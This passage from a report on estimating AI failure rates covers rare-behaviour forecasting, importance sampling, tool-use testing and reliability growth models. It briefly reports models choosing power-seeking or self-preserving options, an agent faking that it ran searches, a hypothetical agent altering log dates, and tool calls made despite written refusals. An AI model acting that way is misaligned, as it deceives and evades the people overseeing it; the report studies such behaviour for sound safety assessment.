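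The method assumes that the logged failures are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and that the next failure will come from the same distribution. A new model version breaks this assumption, and so does a user who triggers an odd failure three times in one afternoon. That failure no longer looks like a single case, so the estimate comes out too low. The estimate also depends on how people sort the failures. If an engineer files all 12 single cases under "other", it drops to zero although the agent hasn't changed. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) suggests counting a failure as new if the fixes already in place for earlier failures would not deal with it.

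Software testers already use the estimate. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, compared testing to a survey of species in a rain forest, where ecologists use the number of species seen only once to estimate how many they have missed. He ran a fuzzer, a tool that automatically generates large numbers of inputs, on six security-critical programs for a total of 8.2 months. The species were the different paths the inputs took through the code. A fuzzer's inputs are not independent, because it builds new ones from earlier ones that found something, but the estimates were reasonably accurate and improved as testing went on.

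Even if no error has appeared, the chance of a new species is an upper limit on the chance of an error, provided that any undiscovered error would show up as a new species (*Assurances in Software Testing*, 2018). For AI, the main difficulty is that the estimate applies to the inputs the fuzzer generates, and users send different ones. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea to deployed learning systems by counting both conditions that have never appeared and those that the data cover too rarely for the system to be reliable.

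A developer who recalculates the estimate every evening and releases the model the first time it looks low will tend to stop testing when luck has made the estimate too low. Li and colleagues devised an upper limit on the chance that the next session contains a new kind of failure, and it remains valid whenever the developer stops.

Their method resembles a betting game. For each possible value of that chance, such as 1 percent, an imaginary gambler bets that new failures are rarer than that. The gambler gains money after every session without a new failure and loses money after every new failure. If the true chance were 1 percent or more, the gambler would have at most a 5 percent chance of ever turning $1 into $20, so if this happens, the developer can rule out a chance that high. With the largest stake, about 300 sessions without a new failure are enough, which agrees with 3/*n*. The full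 method averages over many stakes and starting points, so it needs more sessions. In a test on records of real coding-agent sessions, it gave tighter limits than a Good-Turing limit that made no allowance for repeated checks.

The basic guarantee assumes that the test sessions come from the same mix as real use and that someone correctly identifies every failure. Extensions allow for known differences in the mix and for an automated judge whose work people partly check. Neither this limit nor the Good-Turing estimate accounts for severity, since a misspelled file name and a deleted database each count as one new kind. A developer worried only about catastrophes could count only those, but the log would then usually be empty, leaving no data for the Good-Turing estimate.

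## Forecasting rare behavior at deployment scale

When testing turns up no catastrophic failures, a developer can often measure how close the model came to one. A model's responses vary from run to run, so a query that got a harmless answer may still have had a 1-in-10,000 chance of a harmful one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses these small probabilities to forecast failures that would probably not appear in a test of 1,000 queries but would appear in a large deployment.

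### The chance behind each response

Jones and colleagues define a query's elicitation probability as the probability that one response sampled from the model shows a given bad behavior. If the behavior is writing one particular sentence, the tester can compute this probability in a single run by giving the model the query followed by the sentence and multiplying together the probabilities the model assigns to the sentence's tokens. If many different responses would count as bad, the tester has to sample hundreds of responses to the query and count the bad ones, which takes far more compute.

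Suppose a developer measures 1,000 queries in this way and finds that the highest elicitation probability is 1 in 10,000 and the tenth highest is 1 in 1 million. Sampling one response to each query would almost certainly have produced no failures, and the 3/*n* limit would then have allowed a failure probability of up to 3 in 1,000. The measured probabilities are more informative than that clean run because they show how quickly the risk rises toward the top of the ranking.

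### Extending the tail

In this test, the top 1 in 100 queries reach a probability of 1 in 1 million, and the top 1 in 1,000 reach 1 in 10,000. The developer wants to know what the top 1 in 100,000 would reach. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as the worst flood in a century, shows that the maximum of a large sample tends toward one of three shapes under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assume the shape called Gumbel and apply it to a score calculated from the elicitation probability *p*:

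*ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*).

A higher probability gives a higher score, and the score has no upper limit. If the tail is Gumbel, the logarithm of the share of queries above a high score falls along a straight line:

ln(share of queries above *ψ*) = *aψ* + *b*, with *a* negative.

Among *n* queries, about one should lie in the top 1/*n*. Setting the share to 1/*n* and solving gives the score to expect from the worst query, which then converts back to a probability:

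*ψ*(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*) ÷ *a*, and *p*(*n*) = exp(−exp(−*ψ*(*n*))).

The paper prints the solved equation with the sign of *b* reversed. Jones and colleagues fit *a* and *b* by least squares to the ten highest scores. Fitting only the two points above gives *a* = −5.68 and *b* = −19.5.

| Queries | Score of the worst query | Its chance of a bad response |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −2.63 | 1 in 1 million |
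| 1,000 (measured) | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | 1 in 60 |
| 1 million | −1.00 | 1 in 15 |
| 100 million | −0.19 | 1 in 3.4 |

A likelihood category depends on the average failure probability over all queries, though, not only on the worst one. Averaging along the fitted line gives about 1.3 failures per million queries from the top 1 percent. The other 99 percent of queries each have a failure probability below 1 in 1 million, so together they add at most one more per million. That makes the failure "remote" per query on the military standard's example scale, just above the boundary with "improbable". A service with 100 million such queries a day would see between 130 and 230 failures a day. More than nine tenths of the 1.3 comes from queries rarer than 1 in 1,000, so the category depends almost entirely on the part of the line that nobody has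 measured.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues studied two kinds of behavior, misuse and misaligned actions. For misuse, they had a version of Claude without the usual safety training write 100,000 queries on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, then measured how likely older Claude models were to give a specific harmful answer. For misaligned actions, they wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that assign a model a role such as sales or medical assistant. They then asked two-option questions and measured how often each prompt led the model to choose an answer that involved seeking power, preserving itself, or copying itself or important information elsewhere.

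The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast behavior over as many as 90,000, a factor of 900 at most. To forecast the chance of at least one bad response, they went from 1,000 queries to 500,000. The comparison method fits a bell curve to all the scores, while their method fits a line to the highest ten. The table gives the average logarithmic errors as factors, so 10 means a typical forecast was ten times too high or too low.

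| Quantity | Line through the tail | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: worst query's probability | 50 | 235 |
| Misuse: share of queries above a set probability | 6 | 4,500 |
| Misuse: chance of at least one bad response | 19 | 330 |
| Misaligned choice: worst system prompt's probability | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Misaligned choice: share of prompts that produce it | 11 | 12,500 |

The bell curve forecasts poorly because it describes typical queries well but rare ones badly. For misuse, fitting the tail was also safer because it underestimated the worst query 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the bell curve.

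Some forecasts were off by far more than the average error. Jones and colleagues report that 72 percent of the worst-query forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the average error of a factor of 50, the remaining 28 percent must have been off by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. In some of these cases, both the forecast and the actual value may have been negligible. Larger tests improved accuracy, and 86 percent of forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten.

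Jones and colleagues think the method could extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. But going from 1,000 queries to 100 million takes five tenfold steps, and their longest comparisons covered about three. In their related experiment on choosing between two models as automated testers, forecasts tended to be too high, and the error grew with the length of the extrapolation.

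### Estimating the small probabilities cheaply

The single-run shortcut works for one fixed sentence, but a model can give the same harmful advice in many wordings. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of any harmful response with importance sampling, which means sampling from a distribution where the rare event is common and then reweighting the results to correct for this.

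They make an unsafe version of the model by changing the numbers it computes internally, so that it refuses less often. They sample responses from this version and use a judge model to mark the harmful ones. Each harmful response then counts in proportion to how likely the original model was to write it:

estimate = average of *h*(*x*) × *p*(*x*) ÷ *q*(*x*),

where *h*(*x*) is 1 if response *x* is harmful and 0 if not, and *p*(*x*) and *q*(*x*) are its probabilities under the original and unsafe versions.

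Suppose the original model gives a harmful response once in 10,000 tries, the unsafe version does so once in five, and each harmful response is 2,000 times as likely from the unsafe version. Among 500 samples from the unsafe version, about 100 are harmful, and each counts as 1/2,000. The estimated rate for the original model is therefore 100 × 1/2,000 ÷ 500 = 1/10,000, which matches its true rate. Five hundred samples from the original model would contain no harmful response 95 percent of the time.

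Angell and colleagues tested importance sampling on five open models with 313 harmful requests, using 10,000 ordinary samples per request as the reference. It matched the reference with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6 percent of the requests, but over 10,000 samples per request it did so at least once for 74 percent of them. The test can't verify estimates much below 1 in 10,000, because rarer responses seldom appear in the reference, so it can't confirm one published estimate of 5 in a trillion.

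The estimates also depended heavily on wording. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the target. For one question about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about 1 in 8 million for the original wording and 0.28 for the worst rewrite. An estimate for one wording can therefore be a poor guide to how the model will answer people who ask the same thing in other words.

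To predict risk on new queries, they took the 7,725 rewrites and randomly assigned 30 percent to a test set and 70 percent to a simulated deployment. If *F*(*τ*) is the share of test queries with a harm probability no higher than *τ*, the chance that at least one of *n* new queries exceeds *τ* is

1 − *F*(*τ*)ⁿ.

Angell and colleagues report that this gave a reliable approximation for the deployment queries at several thresholds. The test was easier than it sounds, because with 25 rewrites of each request, a random split almost certainly puts at least one version of every request in the test set. The deployment queries were therefore new wordings of requests already tested. The deployment set was also only 2.3 times as large as the test set, and the formula doesn't extrapolate. If one of the 2,318 or so test queries exceeds *τ*, it predicts a 90 percent chance that at least one of the 5,407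 deployment queries will. If none does, it predicts zero, however large *n* becomes. They suggest feeding their estimates into the tail-fitting method of Jones and colleagues, which would remove this limit, but they did not do so in their own test.

Their method needs access to the model's weights, and they tried it only on single exchanges with models that don't reason at length before answering. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that it also needs examples of the bad output. Yang and colleagues instead adjust the weights step by step toward something related that is easier to score. For an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes data, they suggest scoring only the delete command. They tested this on more than 300 events in two small models, with probabilities as low as 1 in a billion, and had an independent reference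 value for each event. The events included the appearance of particular text, and none involved an agent with real permissions. Someone still has to define the event, and the samples can't prove that the search has found every way it can happen.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, note that methods which search for a triggering input often find none and estimate the probability as exactly zero. An engineer might mistake that zero for evidence that a failure is "improbable" or even "eliminated". In the paper's experiments on very small models, the best estimator depended on whether underestimates were worse than overestimates. For a catastrophic mishap, an estimator that tends to err high is usually the better choice, because an overestimate leads to an unnecessary review, while an underestimate can cause a necessary review to be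 skipped.

### When deployment differs from the test

These forecasts are for larger numbers of the same kind of query used in testing. A model instructed to extract a particular piece of information wrote all the misuse queries, so a forecast for 90,000 queries covers 90,000 such attempts. If 1 in 10,000 of a chatbot's real queries is such an attempt, 90,000 attempts correspond to 900 million queries. People who want harmful answers also change their approach when it fails, which Jones and colleagues did not study.

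*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* compares OpenAI's forecasts with real use. Its researchers took conversations with an earlier model, had a new model write the next reply, and compared the misbehavior rates with those measured after release. Forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five. The largest miss for GPT-5.4 was on using the browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. OpenAI forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns and later measured 35.2, 21 times as many. The researchers traced most of the error to differences between the simulated and real software, and only a little to changes in what users asked. Both rates are "remote" per turn, so the error would not have changed the category.

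The tail can also change shape beyond the test. Suppose 1 query in 5,000 uses an odd format on which the model always fails. A test of 1,000 queries has an 82 percent chance of containing none of them, in which case its ten highest scores would not reveal the problem. For 100,000 queries, the line in the earlier example would forecast that the worst one fails once in 60 tries, but about 20 would fail every time. The line can also overestimate the risk. It always approaches certainty as the number of queries grows, and in the example it reaches a probability of one half at about 2.4 billion queries. If a filter blocks the worst inputs, the true maximum may stay far lower. Because the line always approaches certainty, the method can never support the category "eliminated".

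Finally, someone must specify the bad output in advance, so a score for leaving the storage area would miss a log-cleaning agent that altered the dates on its logs. OpenAI's simulation helps a little because the researchers also ran an automated audit of the replies for new kinds of misbehavior. In retrospect, the audit would have caught the calculator habit before release.

### A tool that the test left out

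Suppose the company tests the agent's model only in conversation and gives it database access on the day of deployment. The model has no way to delete a billing table during the test, so the probability that it does so is exactly zero. The score for a probability of zero is minus infinity, so there is no line to extend. The company could measure how often the model agrees in writing to delete the table, but agreeing to delete it is a different event from deleting it.

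Recent experiments suggest that written answers are a poor substitute for tests with tools. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open models matching requests with and without tools. Of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, between 10 and 52 percent led to an unsafe tool call once it had tools. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-14B refused 76 and 75 percent of harmful requests in chat, but 23 percent of Llama's refused requests led to unsafe calls, compared with 52 percent of Qwen's. A company therefore can't convert a chat result into a tool result by multiplying by a fixed factor. The tool versions also named specific tools, so some of the gap may come from wording. Since all these requests were harmful, the percentages don't show how often an agent given a harmless task would misbehave.

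A judge that reads only the model's text can miss a harmful tool call even when the test includes the tool. In the tests for *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), 33.6 percent of the harmful tool calls came with a written refusal in the same turn. According to *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026), much of the change in how models refuse appears once a tool is available, before anyone instructs the model to act.

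Testers can address this by simulating the tool, so that the agent can use it without doing damage. OpenAI's researchers had a second model imitate the tools' responses, using the original conversation, a copy of the code, records of past tool calls and read-only network access. Another model then tried to tell the simulated runs from real ones. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, compared with 11.6 percent without those aids. The company could give its agent an imitation billing database and a stray password, and then measure how often it tries to get in. This test wouldn't cover a new tool that a customer connects later, and OpenAI's researchers caution that their results are not evidence of robustness to such sudden changes.

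### Which failures a forecast can place

Wider likelihood categories tolerate more forecasting error. A forecast near the middle of "remote", about 3 in 100,000, could be wrong by a factor of 30 in either direction without changing the category. For the narrower "occasional" and "probable", that factor is only about three. Jones and colleagues' forecasts of how often a behavior occurs were off by average factors of 6 and 11, so their method can't reliably separate those two categories.

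Within that margin, a developer can assign a category to a failure that nobody has observed if someone can describe it well enough for a judge to recognize it, ordinary inputs can trigger it, and the tested version has the same tools and settings as the deployed one. The log-cleaning agent's entry into the billing database qualifies if the test includes the database and the password. The altered dates don't qualify until someone thinks to look for them. The exposure of a folder's contents by a 40-word prompt doesn't qualify, because ordinary inputs don't trigger it. If no current version has the ability that a failure requires, testing can't produce any probabilities from which to extrapolate.

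## Reliability growth models and changing versions

Every estimate so far has described one fixed model version, but developers change their models often. They find a failure, change something to prevent it and release a new version. A year's record may then cover dozens of versions, none of which ran long enough for its failure rate to be estimated. Software engineers have dealt with this problem since the 1970s with reliability growth models, which predict future failures from the times of past ones as developers fix the faults that caused them.

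Suppose a new program fails after 2 days of use, then after further gaps of 3, 5, 6, 9 and 13 days, and its programmers repair the fault each time. Nobody knows how many faults are left, but the gaps are growing, and a couple of weeks would be a sensible guess for the next one. A growth model replaces the guess with a formula. An engineer fits the formula to the recorded gaps, then uses it to calculate the chance of a failure in any later period.

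### Four growth models

Statisticians have published many such formulas. These four are among the best known.

| Growth model | Formula | Assumption about repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Jelinski-Moranda | Failure rate before the *i*-th failure = *φ*(*N* − *i* + 1) | The program starts with *N* faults, each causing failures at the same rate *φ*, and each failure leads to the removal of one fault |
| Goel-Okumoto | Expected failures by time *t* = *a*(1 − exp(−*bt*)) | The number of faults is random with mean *a*; each appears at rate *b*, and programmers then remove it |
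| Musa-Okumoto | Expected failures by time *t* = (1/*k*) × ln(1 + *r*₀*kt*) | There is no fixed total; the rate starts at *r*₀, and early repairs lower it more than late ones |
| Littlewood-Verrall | Failure rate before the *i*-th failure = a random draw from a gamma distribution with mean *α*/*ψ*(*i*), where *ψ*(*i*) grows with *i* | Repairs help on average, but any one of them may do harm |

Suppose a program has 100 faults, each causing failures at a rate of 0.002 a day. Under Jelinski and Moranda's assumptions, it starts with 0.2 failures a day, or one every five days. After 50 repairs the rate is 0.1 a day, and the last remaining fault takes an average of 500 days to cause a failure.

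Goel and Okumoto's formula gives the same average curve. With *a* = 100 and *b* = 0.002, the expected number of failures in the first 365 days is

100 × (1 − exp(−0.73)) ≈ 52,

and the rate on day 365 is

*ab* × exp(−*bt*) = 100 × 0.002 × exp(−0.73) ≈ 0.096 a day,

or about one failure every ten days. The actual count after a year would usually fall between 38 and 66. For the next 30 days the formula gives 2.8 expected failures and a 6 percent chance of none, which is useful to a manager deciding how many engineers to keep on the project.

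The choice of formula makes little difference in the first year but a large difference afterwards. In the table below, the Musa-Okumoto curve starts at the same 0.2 failures a day, with *k* set to 0.0126 so that it also reaches 52 failures after a year.

| Time in use | Goel-Okumoto: failures so far | Goel-Okumoto: rate per day | Musa-Okumoto: failures so far | Musa-Okumoto: rate per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
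| 180 days | 30.2 | 0.140 | 29.7 | 0.138 |
| 1 year | 51.8 | 0.096 | 51.8 | 0.104 |
| 5 years | 97 | 0.0052 | 137 | 0.036 |
| 10 years | 99.9 | 0.00014 | 185 | 0.020 |

Halfway through the first year, the two curves differ by half a failure, too small a difference to detect in any record. After ten years, one curve gives a rate of one failure every 20 years and the other gives one every seven weeks.

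Littlewood and Verrall's model allows for repairs that make the software worse. Suppose the average failure rate is 0.020 a day before the ninth failure and 0.018 a day before the tenth, and *α* is 2. The average has fallen, but there is still a 46 percent chance that the repair after the ninth failure raised the rate.

Mičko, Chren and Rossi (2022), in *Applicability of Software Reliability Growth Models to Open Source Software*, fitted nine growth models to bug reports from 88 projects, covering nearly 384,000 defects. On average, the models explained between 90 and 98 percent of the variation in the running total of defects. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a running total can only rise, and most smooth rising curves will follow it closely. Mičko and colleagues also cite a study of five projects in which the model that best fitted the past data was the worst at predicting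 later defects.

### A worst case that needs no curve

In 1996 Bishop and Bloomfield derived a limit that doesn't depend on the shape of the curve. They assumed that a program starts with *N* faults of any frequency and that programmers remove each one as soon as it causes a failure.

A fault with rate *λ* is still there after time *T* with probability exp(−*λT*), so it adds *λ* × exp(−*λT*) to the expected failure rate. A fault that causes failures often adds little, because somebody has almost certainly found it by then. A very rare fault also adds little, because it hardly ever causes a failure. The worst fault lies in between, at *λ* = 1/*T*, and adds 1 ÷ (*eT*), where *e* is about 2.718. For all the faults together,

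failure rate ≤ *N* ÷ (*eT*).

With 100 faults and a year of use, the limit is 0.101 failures a day. The Goel-Okumoto rate is nearly as high, at 0.096, because the rate per fault of 0.002 a day is close to the worst possible value of 1/365. After ten years the limit is 0.0101 a day, 75 times the Goel-Okumoto figure. The lower figure depends on the assumption that all the faults are about equally easy to find. Adams's IBM data make that assumption hard to defend, because some faults appeared once in 5,000 years of use and others far more often.

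The limit falls only in inverse proportion to total use, so halving it means doubling the running time. Calculating it also requires a value for *N*, and it holds only if repairs are perfect and the pattern of use does not change.

### Waymo's 528 disengagements

Zhao and colleagues, who applied conservative Bayesian inference to fatal crashes, used reliability growth models for disengagements, which are much more common. A disengagement occurs when control of a self-driving car passes to the human driver. Waymo reported 528 of them over 51 months of tests on public roads in California, and it kept updating the software throughout.

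Zhao and colleagues tested eight growth models rather than choosing one in advance. After each disengagement, they used the models to forecast the distance to the next disengagement, and then compared the forecasts with what happened. Forecasts from the Goel-Okumoto model were somewhat optimistic, and those from Littlewood-Verrall and a related model by Littlewood were more pessimistic.

The check for bias used the probability that each model had given to a gap between failures no longer than the one that occurred. If a model is well calibrated, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If its forecasts are too optimistic, real gaps tend to be shorter than forecast and the probabilities bunch near 0. Most of the models were biased in one direction or the other, and Musa-Okumoto was the best calibrated.

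Statisticians can use a known bias to correct later forecasts, which they call recalibration. For example, if 60 percent of past gaps were shorter than the forecast median, the corrected median should be lower. Recalibration removed much of the bias from most models, although it made Musa-Okumoto's forecasts slightly too pessimistic. It also brought the forecasts closer together, and four of the five models that Zhao and colleagues plotted then roughly agreed. After about the 400th disengagement, these four were more accurate than the fifth, Goel-Okumoto, which still predicted longer distances. The best estimate was a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement.

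If the rate were constant, a median of 7,500 miles would mean about 0.092 disengagements per 1,000 miles. This is close to the 0.083 that Waymo recorded between December 2017 and November 2019, so the estimate seems reasonable. However, the individual gaps between disengagements are partly artificial because Waymo had reported only monthly totals. Zhao and colleagues placed the disengagements at random points within each month and repeated this to see whether the placement mattered.

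They warned strongly against using such a forecast to decide whether a safety-critical system is good enough. Even if past forecasts were accurate, they don't justify high confidence in the forecast for the version after the latest change, which is the one that matters. That change could have made the car far worse, and the forecast would stay the same until the next failure.

Suppose an update makes disengagements ten times as frequent, so that the median distance between them falls from 7,500 miles to 750. The next one will probably come early, but a single gap of 750 miles would be weak evidence of a change, because about 7 percent of gaps were that short even before the update. The test team would need several disengagements to be sure. This is tolerable because each disengagement does little harm, but if the event were a fatal crash, the team would need several fatal crashes to be sure.

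Fewer disengagements may not mean a safer car. Zhao and colleagues note that as the software improves, the human driver may trust it too much and take over less readily when it makes a mistake.

### Is Waymo's rate really falling?

Pan and colleagues returned to the question in September 2026, using the 479 disengagements of four companies from December 2017 to November 2019. They assumed that each company's rate per mile changes by a constant percentage every month, and estimated that percentage from monthly counts and mileage. The simplest version of this calculation treats disengagements as a Poisson process, in which events occur independently at the given rate. Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as expected under this assumption, so they widened the margins of error to match. The ranges below use the wider margins.

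| Company | Disengagements | Estimated change in rate per month | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | −2.1% | −5.1% to +1.0% |
| Cruise | 154 | −7% | −9% to −5% |
| Pony AI | 43 | −14% | −20% to −6% |
| Zoox | 58 | +0.8% | −3.6% to +5.5% |

Waymo's slope was −0.021 on a logarithmic scale, which would amount to a fall of about 40 percent over the two years. Under the simple assumption, its standard error was 0.011, so the fall narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The adjustment raised the standard error to 0.016, and the slope could not be distinguished from zero. Pan and colleagues concluded that Cruise and Pony AI could report measurable improvement, but that Waymo should keep monitoring and not report progress.

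In an earlier study of the same 479 events, *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, Hong, Min and colleagues (2021) were more confident about Waymo. They used the exact date of each event and the mileage of each car, and their best standard curve for Waymo fell from about 0.1 to about 0.05 disengagements per 1,000 miles. Both studies estimated a falling rate and differ mainly in how certain that estimate is. The 2021 results still give some reason for caution, because three growth curves with different long-run behavior scored within a point of one another for Waymo on a standard measure that balances fit against complexity. A flexible curve that could change slope scored 13 points better than any of them, which suggests that the rate did not follow a simple formula.

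Pony AI's percentage improvement overstates its progress. Hong, Min and colleagues found that all of its disengagements in the first 200 days came from two cars that had driven very little, which put the starting rate at around 10 per 1,000 miles. The best standard curve also differed by company, so an engineer couldn't choose a formula from one company's record and rely on it for another.

### Retraining as a repair

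Self-driving software is partly ordinary code. A language model is less like the programs that reliability growth models were designed for, and retraining it breaks those models' assumptions in several ways.

Jelinski and Moranda's *N* and Goel and Okumoto's *a* are counts of separate faults that someone could remove one at a time. A trained network has no such set of faults. For example, the log-cleaning agent tends to stray when people ask it to free as much space as it can. One engineer might call this a single fault, and another might count one for every phrasing that triggers it. After a year, Bishop and Bloomfield's limit on the failure rate is 0.001 failures a day for one fault and 1 a day for a thousand. The formula isn't useful until someone decides how to count faults, and there may be no right way to do it.

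Repairing an AI model by retraining it is also riskier than repairing conventional software. A programmer who corrects one line leaves the rest of the program unchanged. Even so, Mičko and colleagues note that software repairs are likely to introduce new faults, which testers are less likely to find because they test less thoroughly the second time. Retraining can change any of the weights, so teaching an agent to stay out of the billing database may alter how it handles dates. Pan and colleagues describe an experiment in which Faddi and colleagues repeatedly attacked an image classifier and retrained it, and found that its accuracy could fall and later recover. Littlewood and Verrall's model allows for such setbacks, but it assumes that repairs help on average, which needs to be checked for retraining. Adding an input filter or permission check is much closer to a classical repair because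 it leaves the weights unchanged.

The work changes along with the version. Suppose an agent fails on 1 percent of easy tasks and 20 percent of hard ones, and 5 percent of its tasks are hard. It then fails on about 2 percent of tasks overall. The next version halves both failure rates, and customers are so pleased that 40 percent of the tasks they send are now hard. The overall rate becomes

0.6 × 0.005 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.043,

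more than twice what it was, although the new version is better at everything. A growth model fitted to the failure log would show decline. Growth models that count in days also miss changes in traffic. Zheng, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR*, suggest an overall error rate instead for systems such as chatbots.

Finally, the failure rate may never approach zero. Hong and colleagues, in their survey of AI reliability, argue that an AI algorithm may contain errors that nobody can remove. They cite a model that Bastani and Chen proposed in 1990, which adds a constant rate to the falling one. With the Goel-Okumoto curve from before and a constant *c*, the rate becomes

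*ab* × exp(−*bt*) + *c*.

If the constant *c* is 0.02 failures a day, the program will have about 7 failures in the first year on top of the expected 52. Chance alone moves the yearly count by about that much, so the first year's record would probably not reveal *c*. After ten years, *c* would account for nearly all the remaining failures, and the failure rate would be about 150 times what the formula gives without it.

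### Where growth models still help

These objections apply most strongly to long-range forecasts of rare failures. Growth models remain useful for planning tests of frequent failures. Zhao and colleagues recommend them for that purpose when data is plentiful, and suggest that they can also supply a starting belief for a Bayesian assessment of the current version. A team that expects three failures in the next month can schedule people to investigate them, and if ten occur, it will quickly know that something has changed.

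Pan and colleagues propose treating every retraining, policy change or tightened permission as a repair, and recording the version, tools and amount of use with each failure so that engineers can compare failure rates before and after each repair. They propose the same for systems that modify themselves, with a person confirming any important change.

If both versions get the same amount of use, such a comparison needs about 24 failures before the change and 12 after it to distinguish a halved failure rate from luck at the usual 95 percent level. For the log-cleaning agent, with its failure probability of 0.0039, that takes roughly 6,200 requests with each version. A vendor with many customers can collect them in days, but a failure that occurs once in 10 million requests would require 240 million requests per version.

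The comparison has to use the same kind of requests for both versions. Suppose a model has a random 10 percent chance of failing on each of 1,000 prompts. A tester runs them all, has the model retrained, and reruns only the roughly 100 prompts that failed. About 10 fail again, so the retraining seems to have fixed 90 percent of the problems, but the old version would also have failed on only about 10 of them in a second run. The tester should run all 1,000 prompts on both versions.

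A paper of April 2026 seems at first to give growth models firmer support for AI agents. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) describes an agent's run as a Markov chain, in which the agent moves between states such as planning, calling a tool and retrying until the run ends in success or failure. The probability of each move depends only on the current state. In the simplest case there is a single working state. At each step the agent succeeds with probability *μ*, fails with probability *ε*, and otherwise carries on. The chance that it has succeeded by step *d* is

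*μ* ÷ (*μ* + *ε*) × (1 − (1 − *μ* − *ε*)ᵈ).

When both probabilities are tiny and *ε* is negligible compared with *μ*, this becomes 1 − exp(−*μd*), which is the Goel-Okumoto curve with *a* = 1. With *μ* = 0.002, the agent has a 52 percent chance of succeeding by step 365, which equals the proportion of faults found in the worked example.

The two curves match because both describe waiting for an event that has a small, constant chance of happening at each moment. In Goel and Okumoto's model the event is the discovery of a fault, and for the agent it is the completion of a task. The agent's version stays fixed during its run and no one repairs anything, so the result gives no reason to expect failures to become rarer from one version to the next. The paper's evidence for the limit comes from mathematics and simulation, and tests on raw records of real agents remain future work.

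### What carries over from the previous version

A company that replaces a model version would like to reuse the old version's record. Littlewood, Salako, Strigini and Zhao showed in 2020 that it can be reckless to assess a new system as if it were only as good as the old one, even if the engineers are certain that it is at least as reliable. The assumption seems cautious because engineers usually believe that the new version is better.

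In an example with invented numbers, an assessor has studied the old version and thinks its failure probability is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. The new version is certainly no worse, because its failure probability is 1 in 1,000 if the old one's was 1 in 100, and unchanged if the old one's was 1 in 10,000. The new version then passes 1,000 tests without a failure.

| Starting belief | Chance of the worse value after the tests | Average failure probability |
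|---|---|---|
| Old version's record (1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000) | 1 in 21,000 | 0.0001 |
| Correct belief about the new version (1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000) | 29% | 0.00036 |

The assessor who borrowed the old record estimates a failure probability less than a third of the correct one. A version that fails once in 100 tests would almost never pass 1,000 of them, so the tests nearly rule out the bad case for the old version. A version that fails once in 1,000 tests would pass all 1,000 of them 37 percent of the time. The assessor's estimate is too low because it ignores that the improvement made the remaining flaw harder to find.

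A new version of an AI model may be worse than the one it replaces, however. In 2023 Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of two OpenAI models, both since superseded. GPT-4's accuracy at telling whether a number is prime fell from 84 to 51 percent, about what a coin toss would give, while GPT-3.5's improved. On questions that require several steps of reasoning about facts, GPT-4 improved and GPT-3.5 got worse. Both made more formatting mistakes in their code, which matters to customers whose software runs the code directly. The service used the same model names in both months, so a customer who logged only "GPT-4" would have combined two quite different failure rates.

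The possibility that a new version is worse can outweigh everything in the old record. Suppose that the log-cleaning company has estimated the old version's failure probability at 0.0039 per request, and its engineers are 95 percent sure that the replacement is no worse. They have no idea how bad it would be otherwise. The chance that the next request goes wrong could then be as high as

0.0039 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.054,

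and nearly all of it comes from the 5 percent doubt.

A short test of the new version quickly reduces this. By the 3/*n* rule, 300 independent tests without a failure put the upper limit on the failure rate at 1 in 100. After that, the old record can help only in estimating rates too low for a short test to measure.

Evidence about parts that stay the same carries over much better. If the company puts the same permission check in front of the new model, the months in which that check blocked every stray deletion are still evidence that it works, unless the new model finds a way around it. The log of customer requests also remains useful because it describes the customers rather than the model, and the company can replay it to the new version, as OpenAI's researchers did with past conversations. But customers may start asking for other things once they see what the new version can do.

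## Hazards that need a capability not yet shown

Some hazards depend on an ability that no tested model has yet shown, such as breaking into a small company's network and taking it over without human guidance. Neither the logs of earlier versions nor a forecast from small probabilities can help estimate the likelihood of such a mishap, but it may still become likely within a year because developers keep releasing stronger models.

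### Three factors and a period

Nuclear engineers estimate accidents that have never happened by splitting them into smaller events. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace the method to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which gave each of the smaller events a probability and combined them. They warn that it assumes engineers can list the ways of failing in advance, which suits open-ended AI systems poorly. It is more useful for a hazard that somebody has already described. If the hazard needs a capability, the probability of the mishap within a stated period is

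*C* × *U* × *H*,

where *C* is the chance that the capability exists or appears during the period. *U* is the chance that somebody then uses it harmfully, or that the model misfires by using it unasked. *H* is the chance that harm follows.

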